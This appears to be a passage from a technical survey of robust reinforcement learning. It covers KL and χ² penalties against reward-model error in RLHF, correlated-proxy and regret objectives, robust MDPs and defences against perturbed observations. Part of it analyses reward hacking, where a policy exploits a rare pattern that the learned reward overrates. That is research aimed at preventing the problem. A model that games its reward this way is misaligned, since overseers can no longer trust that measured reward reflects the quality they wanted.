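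The usual safeguard is a penalty β·KL(π, π_ref) on the divergence from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. The derivation above gives its reward set, which consists of all r′ with

E_ref[ exp( (r̂ − r′)/β ) ] ≤ 1,

where the average is over responses from the reference policy. If the true reward is in the set, the penalised objective is a lower bound on the true expected reward. By Jensen's inequality, the average reward of reference responses cannot be lower under r′ than under r̂. And if the learned reward overrates a group of responses by a fixed amount, the set allows for at most β log(1/p), where p is the group's probability under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, this is 0.07 for a group that makes up half of all responses and 1.38 for a group of one in a million.

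Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak. Suppose, for example, that one reference response in a million contains some pattern that raises the learned reward by 2 but lowers the true reward by 1. The mean squared error of the learned reward on reference responses is only 0.000009. But with β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty puts the pattern in 99.8 per cent of its responses, so the true reward falls by almost 1. The penalty doesn't prevent this because moving nearly all the probability onto a one-in-a-million event produces a KL divergence of only about 13.8.

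A χ² penalty with the same weight limits the pattern to 11 responses in a million, because the χ² divergence grows like the inverse of the original probability. The KL divergence grows only like the logarithm of that inverse. Moving away from the reference can raise the average overestimate by at most √(χ² × variance of the error under the reference), by the χ² bound from the section on variance penalties. Fitting a reward model to reference responses keeps that variance small. The guarantee for KL depends instead on the average exponential of the error, which a single rare mistake can make very large (about 10 million in the example).

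A larger β would also help, since β = 0.2 reduces the pattern's share to 2.2 per cent. But how large β must be depends on how rare and how large the errors are, which nobody knows in advance. A larger β also prevents useful changes. Huang and colleagues add a χ² term to the KL penalty in a method that trains directly on preference comparisons. Their guarantee needs the data to cover only the policy they compare against, not every policy that training might reach.

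### Rewards correlated with the proxy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) assumes that the proxy reward used in training has correlation c with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calculates the exact worst case over all rewards with this correlation to the proxy.

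Scale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Let w be the relative change in how often the new policy visits each pair of state and action. Under the reference, w has mean zero and mean square χ², and the gain in any reward is the average of w times that reward. A true reward with correlation c equals c times the proxy plus √(1 − c²) times a part W that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses W to oppose w as far as it can. It cannot use the component of w that lies along the proxy, and the squared size of that component is G², where G is the gain in the proxy. Hence

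worst-case gain = cG − √(1 − c²)·√(χ² − G²).

This identity is exact over the chosen set of rewards, as long as the new policy stays within what the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad.

Laidlaw and colleagues maximise G − √(1 − c²)·√χ². Dividing this by c gives a lower bound on the gain. The penalty applies to all movement away from the reference, including movement along the proxy. For c = 0.4, G = 1 and χ² = 1, the exact worst-case gain is 0.40 and the bound is 0.21. With the same c and G but χ² = 5, they are −1.43 and −2.62.

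Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated tasks and one language-model task. In the language-model task, the reference policy was a model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The table gives averages over five random seeds, in units where the reference policy scores 0 under every reward in the set.

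| Task | True reward, earlier method | True reward, exact worst case | Worst-case reward, earlier method | Worst-case reward, exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

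The new method trains for the worst case and has the better worst case in every task, but it has a lower true reward in three of the five. The comparison of true rewards favours the earlier method, because its setting was the one that gave the best true reward, which a real user could not observe. Every worst-case figure is negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to improve on the reference. An exact solution would do at least as well as the reference, so training also fell short of an exact solution. Results depended heavily on the assumed correlation. In the traffic task, the new method ended with a lower true reward than the reference policy at six of the eight correlation values from 0.1 to 0.8.

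### Regret in place of value

Optimising a policy for its worst-case value can make it cautious about reward errors that do not affect the choice between responses. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) instead let the adversary maximise regret, the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same reward. For each prompt, the adversary may change the rewards of all possible responses by a total of δ.

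With this set, the worst-case value is π·r̂ − δ·maxᵢ πᵢ. The penalty depends only on the largest probability and not on which response has it. The worst-case regret is

δ + maxᵢ( r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ ) − π·r̂,

because the adversary does best by adding δ to the reward of one response that the policy underuses. For two responses with learned rewards 1 and 0 and δ = 2, the value criterion picks each with probability one half. The regret criterion gives the better one 0.75, which still reflects the learned ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, the regret criterion never yields a lower true reward than the value criterion.

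Nobody can list all possible responses to a prompt, so the algorithm samples a group and adds a bonus to responses that have a high learned reward and a low probability. The total change δ grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference, on the reasoning that the learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves away. The divergence sets the adversary's budget but is not a penalty in the training objective.

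In the main experiment they trained a language model with half a billion parameters. The learned reward agreed with a separate, larger reward model on 85.7 per cent of pairs. The table gives each method's highest score on that larger model, measured as improvement over the untrained policy and averaged over five seeds. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms without a robust correction.

| Method | Highest score | Learned reward at that point | KL from the reference |
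|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Reward ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The contrast between 1.43 and 0.79 is informative because the two robust methods had the same information about the budget. The lead over GRPO is smaller and harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues did not use the larger reward model to update the policy, but they used a stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings. Their training loss also contains no KL penalty, so the experiment does not compare the method with that usual safeguard.

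### Does the reward set match real errors?

As with norm penalties in linear regression, every convex penalty on the policy has such a set, so the set's existence is not evidence that it contains the true reward. Suppose the learned reward overrates long responses by 1, a common kind of bias, and half of the reference responses are long. At β = 0.1 the KL set allows for an overestimate of only 0.07 on this group. Moving entirely to long responses gives a KL divergence of log 2, so the penalty is also 0.07 and hardly discourages the move. A χ² penalty of the same weight is 0.1 and does little better. Both penalties are small because they measure how unusual a response is, and long responses are common under the reference policy.

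The correlation set can cover this bias. If the true reward has variance 1, and length is unrelated to it but shifts the proxy up or down by 0.5, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.89. If the analyst knows this correlation, the set built from it contains the true reward. But the set also contains the rewards implied by every other error of the same size, however implausible, which helps to explain the huge negative figures for the traffic and pandemic tasks.

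Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that the usual sets also contain many rewards that differ only in ways that don't affect how policies rank. For any function Φ of the state, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can be added to the reward of each move from s to s′. The added terms cancel along the way, so every policy's return changes by the same constant and the ranking stays the same. An adversary that searches by trial and error can waste effort on such changes. Liu, Summa and colleagues therefore keep one reward from each family of equivalent ones and prove that this leaves the worst-case value unchanged.

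The proof requires the constant to be zero, and the paper's example shows why this matters. Two actions lead to the same next state, and each has a reward between 0 and 1. If the episode ends there, the worst-case return is 0 for every policy. Subtracting the second reward from both fixes the second at 0 and lets the first range from −1 to 1, so the robust agent always takes the second action. Subtracting their average from both instead makes the agent choose each action with equal probability. Both subtractions preserve the difference between the rewards, so a seemingly harmless choice of representative can determine the policy. Worst-case regret avoids the problem because a constant added to every policy's return cancels. In this example, minimising it gives the two actions equal probability, whichever representative is used.

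Knowing what the true reward might depend on can make the set more realistic. In a second version of their method, Liu, Sun and Zheng allow only rewards that are weighted sums of known features with nonnegative weights. With sets built from the proxy's features, the trained policies had worst-case rewards of 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task, compared with 0 for the reference policy. The true rewards also used commute time and political cost, which the proxy lacked. With sets built from those features, the worst-case rewards fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

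## Sequential decisions with uncertain transitions or observations

Changes to the transition probabilities, unlike changes to the rewards, send the agent to different states. Each such error reduces the return by the difference in value between the state the agent expected and the one it reaches, and the error recurs at every step.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, and nothing from then on. In the estimated model, it never breaks. If the true chance of breaking is p per step, the value of a working machine satisfies v = 1 + γ(1 − p)v, so v = 1/(1 − γ + γp). The table shows the effect of p = 0.01.

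| Discount factor γ | Value at p = 0 | Value at p = 0.01 | Loss | Loss if each reward is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 91% | 1% |

For small p the loss is about γp/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the value lost in a breakdown, and the other is roughly the number of steps at which a breakdown can happen. If the agent could repair the machine in one step, the same error would cause a loss of only about 1 per cent at γ = 0.99. The loss from a transition error therefore depends on the value function, which depends on the policy and on the adversary's choices in other states.

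### A separate choice for each state

A robust MDP judges a policy by its worst value over an uncertainty set of models. In 2005 Iyengar, and at about the same time Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to solve such problems under an assumption called rectangularity. It means that the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state, or for each pair of state and action. Errors in one state then place no limit on errors elsewhere, so the adversary can make every state as bad as possible at once. The worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum inside it:

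v(s) = min over the models allowed in s of Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) v(s′) ].

Repeated substitution solves this equation because each round reduces the largest difference between any two candidate value functions to at most γ times its previous size. Each round also requires solving a minimisation problem in every state, but a penalty can replace that minimum with a formula.

### Wasserstein balls over transition models

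Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, carried the Wasserstein approach of the earlier sections over to MDPs. Each of n episodes yields its own estimate p̂ᵢ of the transition model, from counts of the observed transitions. The adversary chooses a distribution over models within type-1 Wasserstein distance α of the empirical distribution of these estimates. For every policy and starting state, they prove that

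average of v(p̂ᵢ) ≥ worst-case value ≥ average of v(p̂ᵢ) − κα, where κ ≤ βγR/(1 − γ)².

Here v(p̂ᵢ) is the policy's value in model i, R is the largest absolute reward, and β is a constant that depends on the distance measure used between models. The result also holds, with a different constant, for values approximated by a linear function of state features. Chen and Paschalidis compare the result with the dual-norm penalties in regression, but those penalties can be exact, whereas here both sides are only bounds.

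The machine example shows how loose the lower bound can be. Suppose the single estimate is p = 0, the distance between models is the difference in p, and γ = 0.99. The constant is then 9,900, which is the rate at which the value falls as p rises from zero. At α = 0.0001 the penalty is 0.99 and the true loss is 0.98. At α = 0.01 the penalty is 99, which leaves a guaranteed value of 1, but the true worst case is 50.3. The value falls fastest at p = 0 and more slowly as p rises, because a machine that is likely to break soon has less value to lose. Unlike in logistic regression, the adversary cannot move far while the slope stays at its steepest.

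A more practical difficulty is that the upper limit on κ is the same for every policy. Subtracting it lowers all values equally, so the penalised problem selects the policy with the best average value over the estimated models, whatever α is. κ itself depends on the policy but has no explicit formula. Computing the average also requires one policy evaluation per estimated model.

Derman and Mannor also prove a guarantee for new episodes. If each episode's transition model is drawn from a fixed distribution and the radius is large enough, the worst-case value is, with high probability, a lower bound on the robust policy's expected value. The required radius shrinks like n^(−1/m), where n is now the number of observed transitions from a state and m is the number of states times the number of actions. On a grid of 25 squares with four moves, m is 100, so halving the radius takes about 10³⁰ times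 as much data. They leave open how tight their bounds are.

### A penalty on the policy and the value function

An exact penalty is available if the adversary chooses a single model near a nominal one with rewards r₀ and transitions P₀. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) lets the adversary change the vector of rewards in each state by up to b in Euclidean norm. The transition probabilities out of each state form a matrix with a row for each next state and a column for each action, which the adversary can change by up to c in Frobenius norm.

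The reward changes cost the agent at most b‖π_s‖₂, as in the previous section, where π_s is the vector of action probabilities in state s. A change Δ in the transitions alters the right-hand side of the Bellman equation by

γ Σₐ Σ_{s′} Δ(s′, a) π(a|s) v(s′).

This is an inner product between Δ and the table with entries π(a|s)v(s′), whose Frobenius norm is ‖π_s‖₂‖v‖₂. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the loss is at most γc‖π_s‖₂‖v‖₂, and the adversary reaches this value by pointing Δ in the opposite direction to the table. Hence

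v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r₀(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P₀(s′|s, a) v(s′) ] − ‖π_s‖₂ (b + γc‖v‖₂).

Derman and colleagues call this a twice regularised MDP because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. For other norms, the dual norms replace the Euclidean ones. For a general convex rectangular set, the penalty is the largest loss the set permits at the current v.

Since v now appears in the penalty, repeated substitution may no longer converge. If two candidate value functions differ by at most D in any of S states, their Euclidean norms differ by at most √S·D. One substitution therefore leaves a difference of at most γ(1 + c√S)D, which is smaller than D if

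c < (1 − γ)/(γ√S).

With 25 states, the limit is 0.022 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0020 for γ = 0.99. If c instead bounds the ℓ1 norm of the change, the factor √S becomes 1.

A second condition ensures that raising v never lowers the right-hand side. It requires c to be no larger than the minimum of Σ uₐP₀(s′|s, a)w_{s′} over nonnegative vectors u and w of length 1. This minimum is the smallest nominal transition probability out of s, though Derman and colleagues write that its interpretation remains unclear. (The entries of a nonnegative vector of length 1 add up to at least 1, so the sum cannot be smaller than the smallest probability, and vectors with a single nonzero entry reach it.) On a grid where each move leads only to neighbouring squares, most transitions have probability zero, so the condition allows no uncertainty in the transitions. The experiments by Derman and colleagues use a grid,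 presumably of this kind, and the algorithm still converged, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

The algorithm is a version of modified policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs.

1. From the current v, compute the value q(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + γ Σ P₀(s′|s, a)v(s′) of each action.
2. In each state, choose the action probabilities that maximise π_s·q(s, ·) − ‖π_s‖₂(b + γc‖v‖₂). This is a projection onto the set of probability vectors. If each action has its own budgets, the best policy simply takes the action with the highest penalised value.
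3. Update v by applying the penalised Bellman equation m times with this policy.
4. Repeat until v hardly changes.

Derman and colleagues tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with two goal squares, worth 1 and 10. Each state-action pair had its own budgets. The table gives the average number of seconds to convergence over five runs. The robust method solves the inner minimisation numerically.

| Task | Ordinary | Twice regularised | Robust |
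|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the uniform policy | 0.008 | 0.02 | 54.8 |
| Finding the best policy, m = 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 118.6 |
| Finding the best policy, m = 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 98.1 |

The penalised and robust evaluations gave the same values, as the theorem predicts, so the penalty saves nearly all of the extra computing time. These experiments measure speed and do not test the policies in a changed environment. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to agents that learn from experience without a model, including deep networks, and tested it on continuous control tasks.

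### Transition probabilities that sum to one

The uncertainty set behind this penalty contains impossible models. Transition probabilities out of a state must sum to 1, so any changes to them must sum to zero, but Derman and colleagues did not require this. For example, suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 1 per step, and γ = 0.9. Both states have value 10 whatever the transition probabilities are. But with c = 0.02 and a single action, the penalised equation gives v = 1 + 0.9v − 0.9 × 0.02 × √2·v, so v ≈ 7.97.

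Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, added the missing constraint. If the changes sum to zero, subtracting a constant ω from all values does not affect the loss. The adversary can therefore achieve no more than the norm of v − ω for the most favourable ω, and the norm of v in the penalty becomes

κ_q(v) = min over ω of ‖v − ω‖_q,

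where ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that limits the change. This is a measure of spread, and it is zero when all states have the same value. For four states with values 10, 6, 5 and 3, the penalties per unit of γc are as follows.

| Limit on the change | Old penalty | New penalty | Meaning of the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10.0 | 3.5 | Half the range of the values |
| ℓ2 | 13.0 | 5.1 | √S times their standard deviation |
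| ℓ∞ | 24.0 | 8.0 | Sum of the upper half minus sum of the lower half |

With an ℓ1 limit, the adversary moves a probability of c/2 from the best next state to the worst. In the machine example with γ = 0.99, c = 0.02 in the working state and c = 0 in the broken one, the new penalty gives 50.3, exactly as in the first table, whereas the old one gives 33.6.

The penalty equals the worst case exactly as long as the radius is too small to make any probability negative. At larger radii the penalty is a conservative bound, because the ball again contains models with negative probabilities. Kumar and colleagues keep the probability of impossible transitions, such as a jump across a grid, at zero in every model. The correction also removes the need for a separate convergence condition, because the worst-case Bellman operator over a set of valid transition models always contracts by the factor γ.

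When the actions in a state share a budget, the penalty is ‖π_s‖_q(b + γcκ_q(v)) and the best policy may randomise. Suppose three actions have values 10, 9 and 5, the budget is Euclidean, and b + γcκ₂(v) = 5. The robust value x of the state solves

(10 − x)² + (9 − x)² = 25,

so x = 6. Kumar and colleagues prove that the agent takes only actions with values above x, here with probabilities proportional to the excess, which gives 4/7, 3/7 and 0. An agent with an entropy bonus would still take the third action occasionally. With an ℓ1 budget the agent chooses evenly among the actions above the threshold, and with an ℓ∞ budget it takes only the best.

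On randomly generated MDPs with 100 states and 20 actions, robust value iteration with shared ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets took 1.1 to 2.1 times as long as ordinary value iteration. Other norms require a numerical search, and with the ℓ10 norm it took 41 times as long. With 50 states and 10 actions, solving the inner problem by linear programming took between 6,600 and 4.9 million times as long as ordinary value iteration, depending on the set. These figures come from only a few runs, but the slowdown from linear programming is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

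### Divergence sets and the variance of the next value

The Euclidean penalty resembles the variance penalty, but it gives every state the same weight, including states that the agent can hardly reach. A χ² ball around P₀(·|s, a) weights them by probability. By the formula from the section on variance penalties, the worst expected value of the next state over a ball of radius ρ is

mean of v(s′) − √(ρ × variance of v(s′)),

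where both the mean and the variance are under P₀(·|s, a). Multiplying the square root by γ gives the penalty in the Bellman equation. As before, the formula is exact until some next state loses all its probability.

If the machine has a nominal breakdown probability of 0.01, a radius of 0.25 lets the adversary raise it to 0.060. At γ = 0.99, this lowers the value from 50.3 to 14.5. If the nominal probability is zero, the penalty is zero at any radius, whereas a norm ball can still include models in which the machine breaks down.

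For a KL ball, the square-root formula is only a small-radius approximation, and its error recurs at every step. If the formula understates the loss by 0.01 per step, the value can be too high by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon therefore requires a smaller radius. The general theorem of Derman and colleagues gives an exact penalty for KL balls, but computing it requires solving the inner problem.

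### Errors that are linked across states

Rectangularity rules out any connection between errors in different states. Suppose a drone has to make a delivery and return. Each leg succeeds with probability 0.9 with a tailwind and 0.5 with a headwind. The wind direction is unknown but constant, so the drone has a tailwind on one leg and a headwind on the other, and the whole trip succeeds with probability 0.45. A rectangular adversary can choose a headwind for both legs, which gives 0.25. If delivery by road succeeds with probability 0.4, the robust agent sends the parcel by road, although the drone is more likely to succeed in either wind direction.

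Without rectangularity, the Bellman equation no longer gives the worst case, because the worst model for one state may be incompatible with the worst model for another. Memory can also become useful, because earlier transitions can reveal something about later ones, as when an outward flight reveals the wind on the way back. Kumar and colleagues and Derman and colleagues both point out that the problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets.

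At small radii, one can calculate how much a rectangular set exaggerates. Suppose the adversary has a single Euclidean budget c for the transitions of all state-action pairs together. To first order, changing the transitions at one pair affects the return in proportion to how often the agent visits that pair. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the largest loss is about

γcκ₂(v)‖μ‖₂/(1 − γ),

where μ is the vector of visit shares from the previous section and v is the value function in the nominal model. The smallest rectangular set that contains all these models gives each pair its own budget of c, and the factor ‖μ‖₂ becomes 1. If the agent divides its time evenly among 100 pairs, ‖μ‖₂ is 0.1, so the rectangular penalty is ten times too large. With a shared budget, the penalty also favours policies that spread their visits widely, as the state-entropy bonus of Ashlag and colleagues does.

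The main defence of rectangular sets is that they are safe and tractable. Any uncertainty set lies inside a rectangular one, so the rectangular worst case is a lower bound on the true worst case. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) strengthens the case for tractability by showing that, for sets with an ℓ∞ limit, the number of arithmetic steps policy iteration needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however many digits its numbers have. Such a result was already known for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor.

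But a safe bound can still lead to a bad decision, as the drone example shows. According to Derman and Mannor, one main reason robust MDPs remain hard to use is that it is difficult to build an uncertainty set that is not too conservative. Some researchers have looked for sets in between. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu limit the number of states whose parameters may deviate at once. Goyal and Grand-Clément studied another kind of linked set, and Kumar and colleagues note that at least one optimal policy for it is deterministic.

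The appropriate uncertainty set depends on the source of the errors. When one unknown physical quantity, such as the wind, affects all the transitions, treating them as separate ignores the known link between them. If the analyst estimated each transition from separate data, a rectangular set contains the plausible models, but also models in which a hundred independent estimates are all wrong in the most harmful direction. A shared budget is more realistic in that case.

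Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly and suit large problems, but they face a further difficulty even with rectangular sets. If only the rewards are uncertain, with a Euclidean budget b in each state, the gradient has the usual form with q(s, a) replaced by q(s, a) − bπ(a|s)/‖π_s‖₂, where q includes the effect of the penalty on later rewards. The agent can estimate this gradient from experience in the nominal model. With uncertain transitions, the penalty also contains v, which changes with the policy. Derman and colleagues leave this case open. One alternative is to simulate several candidate models in parallel and update on the worst outcome, but this restricts the uncertainty set to a finite list.

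A simpler set avoids the problem. In Wang and Zou (2022), the adversary can, with probability R, replace the next state with any other. The worst-case expected value of the next state is then (1 − R) times the expected value under the nominal model plus R times the lowest value of any state. Kumar and colleagues report that Wang and Zou's policy gradient method for this set converges to the global optimum if the policy's parameters are the action probabilities.

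### Perturbed observations

An adversary can also leave the environment unchanged and falsify what the agent observes. For example, a robot at position s may receive a sensor reading s̃ that differs from s by at most ε in each coordinate. The robot then draws its action from π(·|s̃), but its reward and next state still depend on the true state s. The attack works like an adversarial example for a classifier, except that it can recur at every step and lead the agent into states it would otherwise avoid.

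The natural defence is a penalty that keeps the policy smooth, so that a small change in the observation hardly changes the action probabilities. An early version, SA-Reg, penalises the total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|s̃), which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, for the worst s̃ within ε of s. In practice, training uses proven bounds on the network's output over all permitted observations. A policy that ignores its observations has zero penalty, however badly it performs, so the penalty has to be balanced against the ordinary training objective. The penalty also does not protect against changed transitions.

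Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, relate such penalties to the loss of return under attack. They first correct the bound behind SA-Reg. If R is the largest absolute reward, then

return without attack − return under the worst attack ≤ (2R/(1 − γ)²) × average total variation distance,

where the average is over the states that the agent visits without an attack. A wrong action can cost at most 2R/(1 − γ), the full range of possible values, and the agent has about 1/(1 − γ) steps at which to take one. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the corrected constant is 20,000, compared with 19,802 in the original. The correction is small, but the constant is so large that the bound is informative only if the average distance is below 0.01, because no two returns can differ by more than 200. Like the bound of Derman and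 Mannor, it grows with the square of the horizon.

Two later methods, Radial and WocaR-RL, use different penalties. Radial trains the policy against a pessimistic version of itself, which takes better-than-average actions as rarely, and worse-than-average actions as often, as the perturbation allows. WocaR-RL estimates how well each action turns out if the attack continues afterwards, and favours actions that still do well. Researchers had found that adding SA-Reg to either method improves robustness, and Andam and colleagues set out to explain why.

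Their explanation for Radial is convincing. They prove that the loss of return is at most the Radial penalty, scaled by 1/(1 − γ), plus a multiple of the SA-Reg penalty. The Radial term measures the harm from wrong actions in the states the agent normally visits, and the SA-Reg term accounts for the attack leading the agent to other states.

The corresponding bound for WocaR-RL explains less. With the usual definition of the worst-case advantage, its first term is minus the loss of return that the theorem bounds, so the inequality reduces to the one for SA-Reg. Another theorem gives a better reason for combining the two: from one training update to the next, the change in return under attack is at least the WocaR-RL objective minus multiples of the SA-Reg penalty and the size of the update.

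Andam and colleagues also replace the fixed penalty weight λ with one that adapts during training. Two of their methods, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, set a limit on the loss of return under attack, equal to a share η of the return without attack. The weight rises when the estimated bound on the loss exceeds this limit and falls otherwise. The third, RaC-Mono, requires that the return under attack not fall from one update to the next. To make training practical, they estimate the largest rewards and advantages from recent experience, leave out the terms for the size of the update and rescale the gradients. The guarantee therefore does not fully hold for the trained policies.

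They compared eight methods on three simulated robots that learn to run or hop. For each method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers from three families. The table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return against any of the three families.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
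| Radial with SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding SA-Reg improved both other methods on every robot, in some cases enormously. Smoothness alone was not enough on Walker2d, where the agent trained with only SA-Reg lost more than 90 per cent of its return. An adaptive method did best under attack on each robot, but which one varied, and some adaptive methods did worse than simpler ones. RaC-Radial did worse than plain Radial on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Mono did far worse than WocaR-RL with SA-Reg on Walker2d. For each method, Andam and colleagues report the trained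 agent that performed best under attack, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Returns also varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations above 1,000 for several attacked Walker2d policies.

The limit on the loss did not hold reliably. With η set to 20 per cent, RaC-Radial lost 43 per cent of its return on Hopper. A stricter limit did not always help. Under one family of attacks on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return was 888 with η at 10 per cent and 4,680 with η at 20 per cent.
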